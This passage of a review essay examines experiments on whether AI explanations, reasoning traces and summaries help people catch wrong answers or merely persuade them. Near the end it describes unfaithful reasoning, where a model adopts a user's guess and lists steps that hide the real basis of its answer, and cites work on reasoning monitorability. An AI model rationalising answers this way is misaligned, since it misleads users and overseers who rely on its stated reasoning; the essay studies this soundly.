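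A good deal of psychological research supports this expectation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, review research in which people preferred longer, more detailed explanations and found even explanations with little content compelling. Surface features such as length matter most to readers who are short of time or knowledge. Another such feature is *fluency*, or how easily a reader takes in a text. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, cite research in which fluent explanations made people feel that they understood more without improving their comprehension.

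Fluency is a reasonable sign of competence in a person, because someone who doesn't understand integrals can seldom write a smooth solution to one. But a language model can write fluently in support of almost any answer, including a false one. Training may make this worse, because developers often tune models on which responses people prefer. If people prefer long and satisfying explanations, models will learn to write them whether or not the answer is right.

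If this account is right, experiments should find that showing the reasoning makes people more willing to accept answers (a lower c) but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an unchanged d′).

### Explanations of facts that people could not check

Kim and colleagues tested explanations on 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from "Theta", a fictional AI. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with a one-paragraph explanation, and half came with links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features once.

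| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published acceptance rates. The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to be more plausible than the right ones.

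Without sources, an explanation raised the odds that people would accept a right answer by about 80%. It also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 percentage points, but that increase is only about one and a half times its standard error and would be weak evidence alone. Explanations had the same effect when sources were present, however. Averaged over both cases, they raised acceptance of right answers from 70% to 79% and of wrong answers from 73% to 80%, and the second increase is nearly three times its standard error. Explanations hardly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones but clearly made them more willing to accept both, which is very close to what the persuasion view predicts.

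People also rated explanations of wrong answers about as highly as those of right ones, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52 on a seven-point scale for how well Theta justified its answer. After reading an explanation, 28% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with about two thirds of those who saw a bare answer. An explanation added about two seconds to the time people spent on a right answer and ten seconds on a wrong one. That is hardly enough time to read a paragraph closely, unless the explanation also saved them time thinking about the answer.

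Sources alone, by contrast, made participants 10 points less likely to accept wrong answers and 6 points more likely to accept right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources then made them almost 9 points more likely to accept wrong answers, which undid most of the benefit. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which users can't always count on, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links and ignored them. Those who clicked had chosen to, however, so they may have been more careful people.

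Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Some readers evidently checked the explanations for consistency, but 69.7% is still a high acceptance rate for answers contradicted by their own explanations.

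The inconsistencies in Kim and colleagues' study occurred in three particular questions rather than at random, and those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes a later experiment with Theta, in which inconsistent explanations made participants less confident but did not reliably change how often they answered correctly.

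Two features of the study limit what these results show. First, Theta was wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, explanations would lead people to accept about 79 more right answers and only 7 more wrong ones in every 1,000. Second, the explanations were post-hoc. Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend, and it produced supporting facts, with nothing like a calculation that a reader could redo. Participants mostly could not check these facts because the experimenters had asked them not to search the web.

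### The same pattern before chatbots

Explanations had this effect even before AI could write them in fluent prose. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each condition had about 100 participants. Every group with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For LSAT questions, it was an argument of a sentence or two, which the researchers wrote themselves because no available system could produce a reasonable one.

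Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, for example, accuracy was 89% without explanations and 88% with them. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects canceled out in the average.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to ignore the AI. Explanations apparently persuade people less when they have a strong opinion of their own.

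Bansal and colleagues designed the LSAT arguments to be convincing. One of them shortened a preparation book's explanation of the correct option and wrote arguments in the same tone for the wrong options. Only 2% of the LSAT participants whose comments the researchers analyzed mentioned using an argument to check the AI's reasoning. The researchers concluded that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing", meaning that a reader should be able to tell quickly when the AI's reasoning is suspect.

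### Longer explanations and greater confidence

If people take length as a sign of competence, the same answer should seem more credible with a longer explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with 179 people and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant saw answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. The responses came in three lengths. Those with long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and those with short explanations 24 to 34. The shortest responses were about nine words long and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

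People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. Assuming that long explanations raise confidence more than short ones makes the data 25 times as likely as assuming that they don't.

The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured how often participants rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50, and participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The data favored no difference by about four to one, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an improvement. This is probably the best evidence that longer explanations persuade people without informing them.

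Both scores are low partly because of the design. The experimenters attached "I am sure" and "I am not sure" to answers regardless of the model's confidence, and people reacted strongly to these phrases, which added noise to their estimates. In a separate experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations, and the scores were 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations left out useful information the models had about their errors. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though, the model wrote each explanation after choosing its answer, and most participants knew little about the subject matter.

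More text is not always more persuasive. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with analyses by GPT-5. In seven of the analyses, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so the text contradicted itself. By their statistical model's estimates, participants caught 25% of these errors in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. Each length had only two or three wrong responses, so the peak in the middle may come from the particular questions. The low catch rates are more informative, because participants whose only job was to judge these responses still missed around half or more of the conclusions that did not follow from the reasoning.

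### Traces, summaries and overconfidence

Unlike these experiments, a preregistered study by Fernandes and colleagues used the reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Its 559 participants each worked through ten LSAT questions with an AI. One group saw only the AI's answers. A second saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The AI was right on five of the ten questions, so someone who always followed it would score 5.

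| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment and interest (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Participants with summaries trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more than those who saw only answers, but they scored no better. Participants with full traces scored about half a standard deviation lower than both other groups. All three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly, so the group with full traces overestimated its score the most because it had scored lowest.

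The poor result for full traces is hard to interpret because the group that saw them used a different model. GPT-5 does not reveal its full trace, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that does. They chose questions on which the two models performed equally well, but the models may still have written about their mistakes differently. Hiding the answer behind a button was another difference between the groups. The comparison between answers and summaries, both from GPT-5, has neither problem. In that comparison, summaries made people trust the AI more without improving their results. The published figures do not separate right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear whether people with summaries accepted more of both.

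Participants' comments suggest that about 35% of those with full traces mostly took the AI's answer, and 31% let the trace guide them through the problem. Only 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning. Another 10% found the traces long or confusing, and one participant asked the AI to "dumb it down". Among those with summaries, 29% compared the AI's reasoning with their own.

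Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the cause of the overconfidence. In their statistical model, how much people enjoyed the interaction accounted for part of the traces' effect on overestimation, while their trust in the AI made no clear separate contribution. The researchers take this to support the fluency account, in which people mistake a smooth experience for good performance. But they did not vary enjoyment independently, so people who enjoy using an AI may just tend to overrate themselves. Participants who said that they planned and monitored their thinking more also overestimated their scores slightly more.

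Other experiments on confidence disagree with one another. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. Seeing an explanation afterwards barely changed their accuracy, which was then 49%, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. No group got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so the extra look may have made people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations had no effect on confidence, which averaged 5.78 out of 7 without them and 5.70 when the AI explained its verdict.

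Cohen and colleagues also obtained the result that is hardest to reconcile with the persuasion view. They gave 80 people, 20 in each condition, ten LSAT questions with answers from GPT-5, six of which were right. People who saw only the answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and, when the AI was wrong, found the correct answer 27.5% of the time. For people who also saw explanations written by GPT-5, these figures were 89.2% and 47.5%. Persuasion can explain why they agreed with more of the right answers, but not why they corrected more of the wrong ones, since people who had merely been persuaded would have corrected fewer.

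It is unclear why explanations helped so much here when GPT-5's summaries made no difference to Fernandes and colleagues' participants on the same kind of question. One possible reason is that those participants needed less help. The ones who saw only answers scored 62% with an AI that was right half the time, while Cohen and colleagues' participants scored 48.5% with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Cohen and colleagues' participants would have done better by accepting every answer, so explanations had more room to improve their results. The gain also needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size, because each condition had only 20 people.

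### Five displays of hard examination problems

Palod and colleagues compared traces, summaries and post-hoc explanations in a single experiment, using problems whose steps a reader could in principle check. The problems came from JEE-Bench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school. Palod and colleagues wanted people who could follow a solution but not easily produce one, because someone who can solve the problem doesn't need an explanation.

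The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that reveals its full trace. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw them in a different form:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's reasoning trace;
- the answer with a summary of the trace by another model, GPT-4o mini;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which a third model, DeepSeek V3, argued that it was correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued both for and against it.

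Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the experimenters drew the other four at random. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct verdict.

One problem asked for the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2. R1 answered correctly. In its trace, it cites a symmetry that simplifies the integral, confirms it twice and then integrates by parts, with remarks such as "But we must be cautious". The one-sided explanation gives much the same derivation without the hesitation. The two-sided explanation adds a list of possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, none of which R1 had made.

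| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The d′ and c values here are calculated from acceptance rates published by Palod and colleagues. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

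### What the figures support

The conclusion about traces does not follow from these figures. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Persuasion alone would have raised acceptance of both. Traces did slightly better on discrimination than the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues recommend. They also made people more lenient. Greater leniency and better discrimination both raised acceptance of right answers, but their effects on acceptance of wrong answers canceled out.

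False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, shows the same pattern. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided explanations. Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the bare answer, but in their results every kind of explanation reduced it. They attribute the high rate for bare answers to the participants' limited knowledge. That may well be the reason, but the persuasion view expects explanations to mislead exactly such people.

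The experiment is too small to show that traces inform people, either. The difference in d′ between traces and bare answers, 0.42, is about 1.6 times its standard error. Two-sided explanations lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by about 7 points compared with either traces or bare answers, but this difference is also uncertain, at about one standard error. These standard errors are probably too small, because each person gave eight verdicts and half of the problems were the same for everyone. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

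Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said how well they knew each problem. Their accuracy depended on this in a way that does not suit the persuasion view:

| Participant's view of the problem | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer at once | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
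| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Traces raised accuracy by 12 points among people who could not solve a problem, and false trust fell from 54.3% to 43.9%, even though this group should be the easiest to persuade. One-sided explanations helped them least. The people who did worse with traces and two-sided explanations were those who thought they already knew the answer, perhaps because they gave up a sound judgment after reading the text. Their results deserve little weight, though, because the groups may have been very small. Palod and colleagues do not give the group sizes, but 61.5% and 76.9% match 8 and 10 correct verdicts out of 13. If the groups were that small, two verdicts account for the whole difference between one-sided and two-sided explanations.

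The case against one-sided explanations holds up somewhat better, mainly because of other experiments. Here, one-sided explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. That increase is only half a standard error, too small to be evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the larger and more precise increase that Kim and colleagues found with the same kind of explanation. Even so, one-sided explanations raised the acceptance of right answers much more, by almost 14 points. Readers can test the steps of a mathematical derivation, but a paragraph of unfamiliar facts gives them nothing to test.

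Another result fits the persuasion view better than anything in the overall averages. After each verdict, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages for the group with traces can be converted back into numbers of verdicts:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Found the trace helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
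| Did not find it helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. Almost all of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from cases where they did not find the trace helpful. They found the trace helpful for 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so their ratings only weakly distinguished the two. The traces may therefore have informed people mainly by sometimes failing to convince them. If so, a developer who edited the traces to read more smoothly could remove the signal that readers were using. However, participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

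## The view that it depends on whether checking is worth the effort

Finding an error in an AI's reasoning takes time and concentration. People who expect displayed steps to expose errors tend to assume that readers will make this effort, while people who expect the steps to persuade assume that most readers won't. A third view is that readers check an answer when checking seems worth the effort and otherwise accept it. If so, showing the steps helps only when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out.

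Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues developed this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) to explain why so many experiments had found no benefit from explanations. They drew on the idea from behavioral economics that people weigh mental effort against its likely reward, often without noticing. Someone given an AI's answer can rely on it, which takes no effort, or can solve the task alone or check the answer. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes that work much easier, and in earlier experiments it often didn't. For a question about a text, reading the AI's explanation could take about as much effort as reading the text. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article from Stanford University's HAI institute, Vasconcelos compares this to a professor who explains something complicated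 "in a complicated way".

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea on 731 people recruited online. Participants saw mazes with four exits and had to say which exit the starting point led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

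| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Odds of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size (10, 25 or 50 squares a side), with or without a highlighted route | No clear change with the route in small and medium mazes; about 6 times lower in large ones |
| 2 | 340 (170 of them from Study 1) | Highlighted route or written directions | About 5 times lower with the highlighted route, in medium and large mazes |
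| 3 | 286 (255 of them from Studies 1 and 2) | A route that stopped at the wall or changed color there, in large mazes | About 28 times lower than with the answer alone when the route stopped; zero when it changed color |
| 4 | 114 | Pay of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | About 2.5 times lower with 50 cents |
| 5 | 76 | The pay that people would give up for a highlighted route | Not reported |

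The odds are calculated by reading the published model coefficients as log-odds. The coefficients cannot be percentage points, because one interval runs to 154. Dividing the odds by six would lower an acceptance rate of 50% to about 15%.

The second study gives some evidence against the persuasion view. Some people got written directions, which contained the same information as the highlighted route but were tedious to follow. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. If the mere presence of a detailed justification persuaded people, the group with written directions should have accepted wrong answers more often.

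In the fourth study, highlighting the route lowered the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 12, while raising pay fiftyfold lowered them by a factor of 2.5. Making the check easier apparently did more than rewarding it. The fifth study let people choose between 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and fewer credits for one with its route as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. So people value help more when the task is hard and the help is easy to use, although they may have wanted the route as a shortcut to an answer rather than a way to check one.

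Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the route changed color. This is the most striking result but also the least secure, because only 15 people saw that display, with about three wrong answers each. The true acceptance rate could still be several percent. The color change also warned people where the route became illegal, and a system that can detect this could withhold the unsupported answer instead of showing it.

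A more general limitation is that Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the experiments to keep trust from affecting the results. Participants practiced with the AI first and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right, so they had some idea of how often it erred. The researchers also gave the AI no name and called its answers "suggestions". The studies therefore show what happens when steps make checking easier and people's suspicion stays roughly constant, but they provide little evidence about steps that also make the answer look sounder.

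### Explanations that let the reader verify

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. A route highlighted on a maze does this because following a line takes much less work than searching the maze. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. A passage from a trusted source stating that Einstein was born in Ulm also lets the reader verify an answer about his birthplace. By contrast, highlighting the words that led an AI to call a film review positive shows how the AI decided, but the reader must still judge the whole review.

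It follows that whether an explanation helps depends on whether the reader can check it, not on whether it is post-hoc or a faithful account of the AI's reasoning.

Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks, asking whether people with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone:

| | Tasks | Team did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 5 |
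| Explanation did not | 24 | 3, all of which also did so without explanations |

The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification and could see how each experiment had turned out, so the results may have influenced their choices. One of the five successes is the maze research itself. The two groups also differ in other ways. Eighteen of the 24 explanations that did not allow verification showed which features had mattered to the AI, often for forecasts that no explanation could settle, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Displayed reasoning is more like the written rationales, but there were only seven of those. Fok and Weld classed four of them as verifiable, and only those four helped, which is suggestive but open to the same objection.

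Fok and Weld's analysis of how verification can fail is more useful than the count. An explanation may let the reader check an answer in only one direction. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the reader can tell that the route is illegal, but not that the maze has no legal route. Fok and Weld also suggest that if the question were which of three exits is nearest, showing the shortest route to one of them would not help much, because the reader would still have to find the shortest routes to the other two. An AI can also give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, in which case the explanation doesn't reveal the error. If it gives a bad reason for a right answer, the reader may reject that answer. Even a reader who avoids that mistake must solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

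*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes the claim that explanations must be verifiable to help. An explanation may be statistically related to whether the answer is right, and a reader can use that relationship without verifying anything. For example, if an AI's text contains more hesitation when its answer is wrong, a reader who can't follow the mathematics can still learn to be suspicious of hesitant answers. Palod and colleagues' results hint at something similar, since people rejected far more wrong answers when they found the trace unhelpful. Still, an explanation probably helps most dependably when readers can verify it.

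### A checking inequality

The following inequality is a simplified reconstruction of the view and does not come from any of these papers. A person checks an answer when

p × q × L > C

Here p is the person's own estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that checking would find the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and C is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. The left side is the expected loss that checking would prevent.

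Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.7 and L is 1, so that a check prevents an expected loss of 0.14. The outcome then depends on what the steps do to C and p:

| Display | p | C | Expected loss prevented | Does the person check? | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | No | 100% |
| Steps that make checking cheaper | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | Yes | 30% |
| Steps that also reassure | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | No | 100% |

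According to the view that steps expose errors, laying out the work lowers C and raises q, since errors take less effort to look for and are easier to find. The persuasion view is that fluent steps lower p by making an error seem less likely. The same display can have both effects. With these numbers, if the steps halve the effort of checking, readers will check as long as they think the chance of an error is at least 14%.

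Two experiments already described are near the extremes. Wen and colleagues' programmers knew that every program was broken, so p was 1 whatever the layout, and splitting the programs could only make checking easier. Kim and colleagues' participants mostly had no way to check the facts, so an explanation could do little except lower p.

C is the effort of the easiest check available, including working out the answer oneself. Solving a small maze takes a few seconds, so people check anyway and a highlighted route adds little. In a large maze, checking written directions takes about as much effort as solving the maze, so the directions add little too. A time limit raises C, while making people answer before they see the AI's answer prevents them from accepting it without any thought.

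The inequality leaves out some factors. A reader who finds an error may still not know the right answer, so checking may prevent only part of the loss. Rejecting a correct answer by mistake also does harm. Readers can also skim, which takes little effort but finds fewer errors.

### Prediction and hindsight

A weakness of this view is that it can explain opposite results. If overreliance falls, one can say that the steps made checking easier, and if it rises, that they made people less suspicious. Experimenters seldom measure the effort of checking or people's suspicion. Cohen and colleagues found that GPT-5's explanations helped people with LSAT questions, while Fernandes and colleagues found that its summaries did not. The view is compatible with both results, but no one could have used it to predict which would occur. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of Bansal and colleagues' results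 has the same problem. They suggest that judging reviews was too easy for explanations to help and that the arguments about LSAT questions were too hard to follow, which is reasonable but untested.

The researchers preregistered their predictions for every maze study except the third, and 9 of their 11 hypotheses were supported. The results did not support the other two, that highlighted routes would reduce overreliance in medium mazes and that the effect in large mazes would depend on how much participants enjoyed hard thinking.

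The successful predictions support the theory less strongly than their number suggests. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the route would make no difference in small mazes, and report that it didn't. But the interval for that comparison runs from −1.7 to 2.2, which includes an effect as large as the 1.7 they found in large mazes. The estimate for medium mazes, 0.9, is not clearly different from 1.7 either. The experiments are good evidence that an easy-to-follow route helps in large mazes, but much weaker evidence that it helps *more* there than in smaller ones. That second prediction is what distinguishes this theory from the general view that good explanations help.

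Before the maze studies, the same team preregistered two studies with questions about Wikipedia texts, which were one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one. The AI's explanation highlighted the answer in the text. No large effect appeared, so the researchers stopped early and did not publish the figures. They concluded that five paragraphs are easy to skim, and at least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other did describe skimming or searching. They also changed their theory, at first expecting explanations to add effort on easy tasks and later expecting only that explanations would not reduce it. This is a normal way to develop a theory, but the predictions succeeded after the researchers had switched to a task that suited those predictions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) finds the theory more plausible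 than the idea that explanations inevitably cause blind trust, but also warns against generalizing it.

Wen and colleagues, who are not part of the team, provide better support. They found that splitting programs into subtasks helped a lot with hard problems but hardly at all with easy ones.

### What happens when more is at stake

If people weigh costs and benefits, they should rely on an AI less when mistakes cost more. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for someone who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the task alone. It pays to solve the task only if

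(own chance of being right − AI's chance of being right) × stakes > effort

where the stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If the effort is worth a tenth of the stakes, a person who would be right 80% of the time does better to accept answers from an AI that is right only 75% of the time. Some overreliance is therefore what a sensible person would choose.

Holstein and colleagues then asked 180 people to identify up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence on screen. One group earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. The others earned less for accepting a correct suggestion but could get a bonus for solving an image themselves.

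| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Same, where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Images identified correctly | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

People clearly responded to the money, but their accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as highly significant, which is hard to believe because differences this small (about a tenth of a standard deviation) between groups of 60 would normally be indistinguishable from chance. Some participants also collected the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's answer. The bonus rewarded independent work instead of good judgment, and it largely produced independent work. Participants saw no explanations, so the experiment tests only the part of the theory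 about rewards.

Shaw and Nave (2026) found a result closer to what the view predicts. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 450 people answered short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They could consult an AI, which gave either the right answer or the tempting one, with a brief rationale. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the AI, the payment and feedback raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3% and the acceptance rate for right answers from 87.6% to 92.2%. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so they had not just become more suspicious of the AI.

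The experiment does not show whether the money or the feedback caused the effect. Money raises L, the loss from a mistake, while feedback raises p by showing how often the AI is wrong. Even with both, people accepted well over half of the wrong answers on puzzles that take about a minute to check.

### Misjudged risks and fixed habits

People can weigh costs and benefits sensibly and still go wrong if they misjudge the chance of error. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They offered advice from an AI that was nearly always wrong. In one of their five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". These stakes made people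 ask the AI slightly less often (4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4) and raised their accuracy from 10% to 17%. Yet they said "I don't know" only 2% of the time, compared with 21% for people without the AI.

Reluctance to make an effort cannot explain this, because saying "I don't know" takes no effort. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, compared with 37.7 for those without it. If those ratings are read as percentages, participants with the AI made a reasonable decision to answer given their beliefs, but they badly overestimated their chance of being right.

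People may also fail to notice which answers need checking unless they see some sign of where errors are likely. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no clear difference in how often participants checked wrong and right answers when they saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty. Among participants who saw an uncertainty estimate for the answer as a whole, 51% reported searching the internet when the AI was wrong and 40% when it was right.

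People also misjudge effort. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that they overestimate how much time AI saves on simple tasks and how hard those tasks would be to do alone. Someone who makes that mistake will think checking an answer independently takes more effort than it does.

When people describe their habits, they sound as if they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they checked an AI's output selectively, often depending on how much was at stake, and 38% said they always checked. The users interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) cut back on AI where verifying and repairing its work had become too much trouble. But people's behavior looks less selective. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that the strongest influence on whether people checked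 a chatbot's answer was their tendency to check or not, whatever the context. People who already trusted chatbots checked less. Those who knew more about chatbots did not check more often, but they answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they checked more skillfully.

Stable habits are compatible with this view, because people may have lasting differences in how much they trust an AI and how tiresome they find checking. But stable habits make it less likely that readers decide anew for each answer whether checking is worth the effort. The maze results are averages over many people, so an easier check may have changed some participants' behavior a great deal and others' not at all.

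## Whether the error can be seen in the steps

Someone who carefully checks every step will still accept a wrong answer if no step looks wrong. In the earlier eight-step example, the evaluator caught far fewer wrong answers when half of them had no visibly wrong step. Catching wrong answers therefore depends as much on how often errors show in the steps as on how willing people are to look for them.

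### Three kinds of hidden error

Suppose someone asks an AI which of two bridges opened first. In this invented case, builders started the North Bridge in 1931 and opened it in 1938. They started the South Bridge in 1933 and opened it in 1936. The AI gives this answer:

Which bridge opened first? The North Bridge.<br>
– When did construction of the North Bridge begin? 1931.<br>
– When did construction of the South Bridge begin? 1933.

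Both subanswers are true, but the AI asked the wrong subquestions: they are about construction, and the main question is about opening. An evaluator who looks up the two dates will confirm them and may then accept the answer with more confidence than before. The mistake is visible in the steps, but only to an evaluator who compares the subquestions with the main question instead of just checking each step separately.

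An AI can also leave out a relevant fact. Suppose it adds that the same firm built both bridges to similar designs, so they should have taken equally long to build. The conclusion now follows reasonably from the steps, but it is wrong because the AI doesn't mention a flood that stopped work on the North Bridge for four years. Only an evaluator who knows about the flood, or who looks up the opening dates, will find the error. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which each step seems to follow from the last but the text skips reasoning that only a strong model could fill in.

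Finally, the stated steps may not have produced the answer. Perhaps the user wrote "I think it was the North Bridge", and the model adopted this guess and then listed dates that fitted it. *TRACE* (2026) summarizes earlier research on such unfaithful reasoning, which found that answers can stay the same when researchers cut or corrupt the reasoning, and that reasoning models mention the hints they used only a minority of the time. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that better reasoning performance does not imply more transparent reasoning, so more capable models won't necessarily solve this. An evaluator who knew that the answer came from the user's guess would have good reason to doubt it, but the steps don't show where it came from.

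### Which flaws people notice

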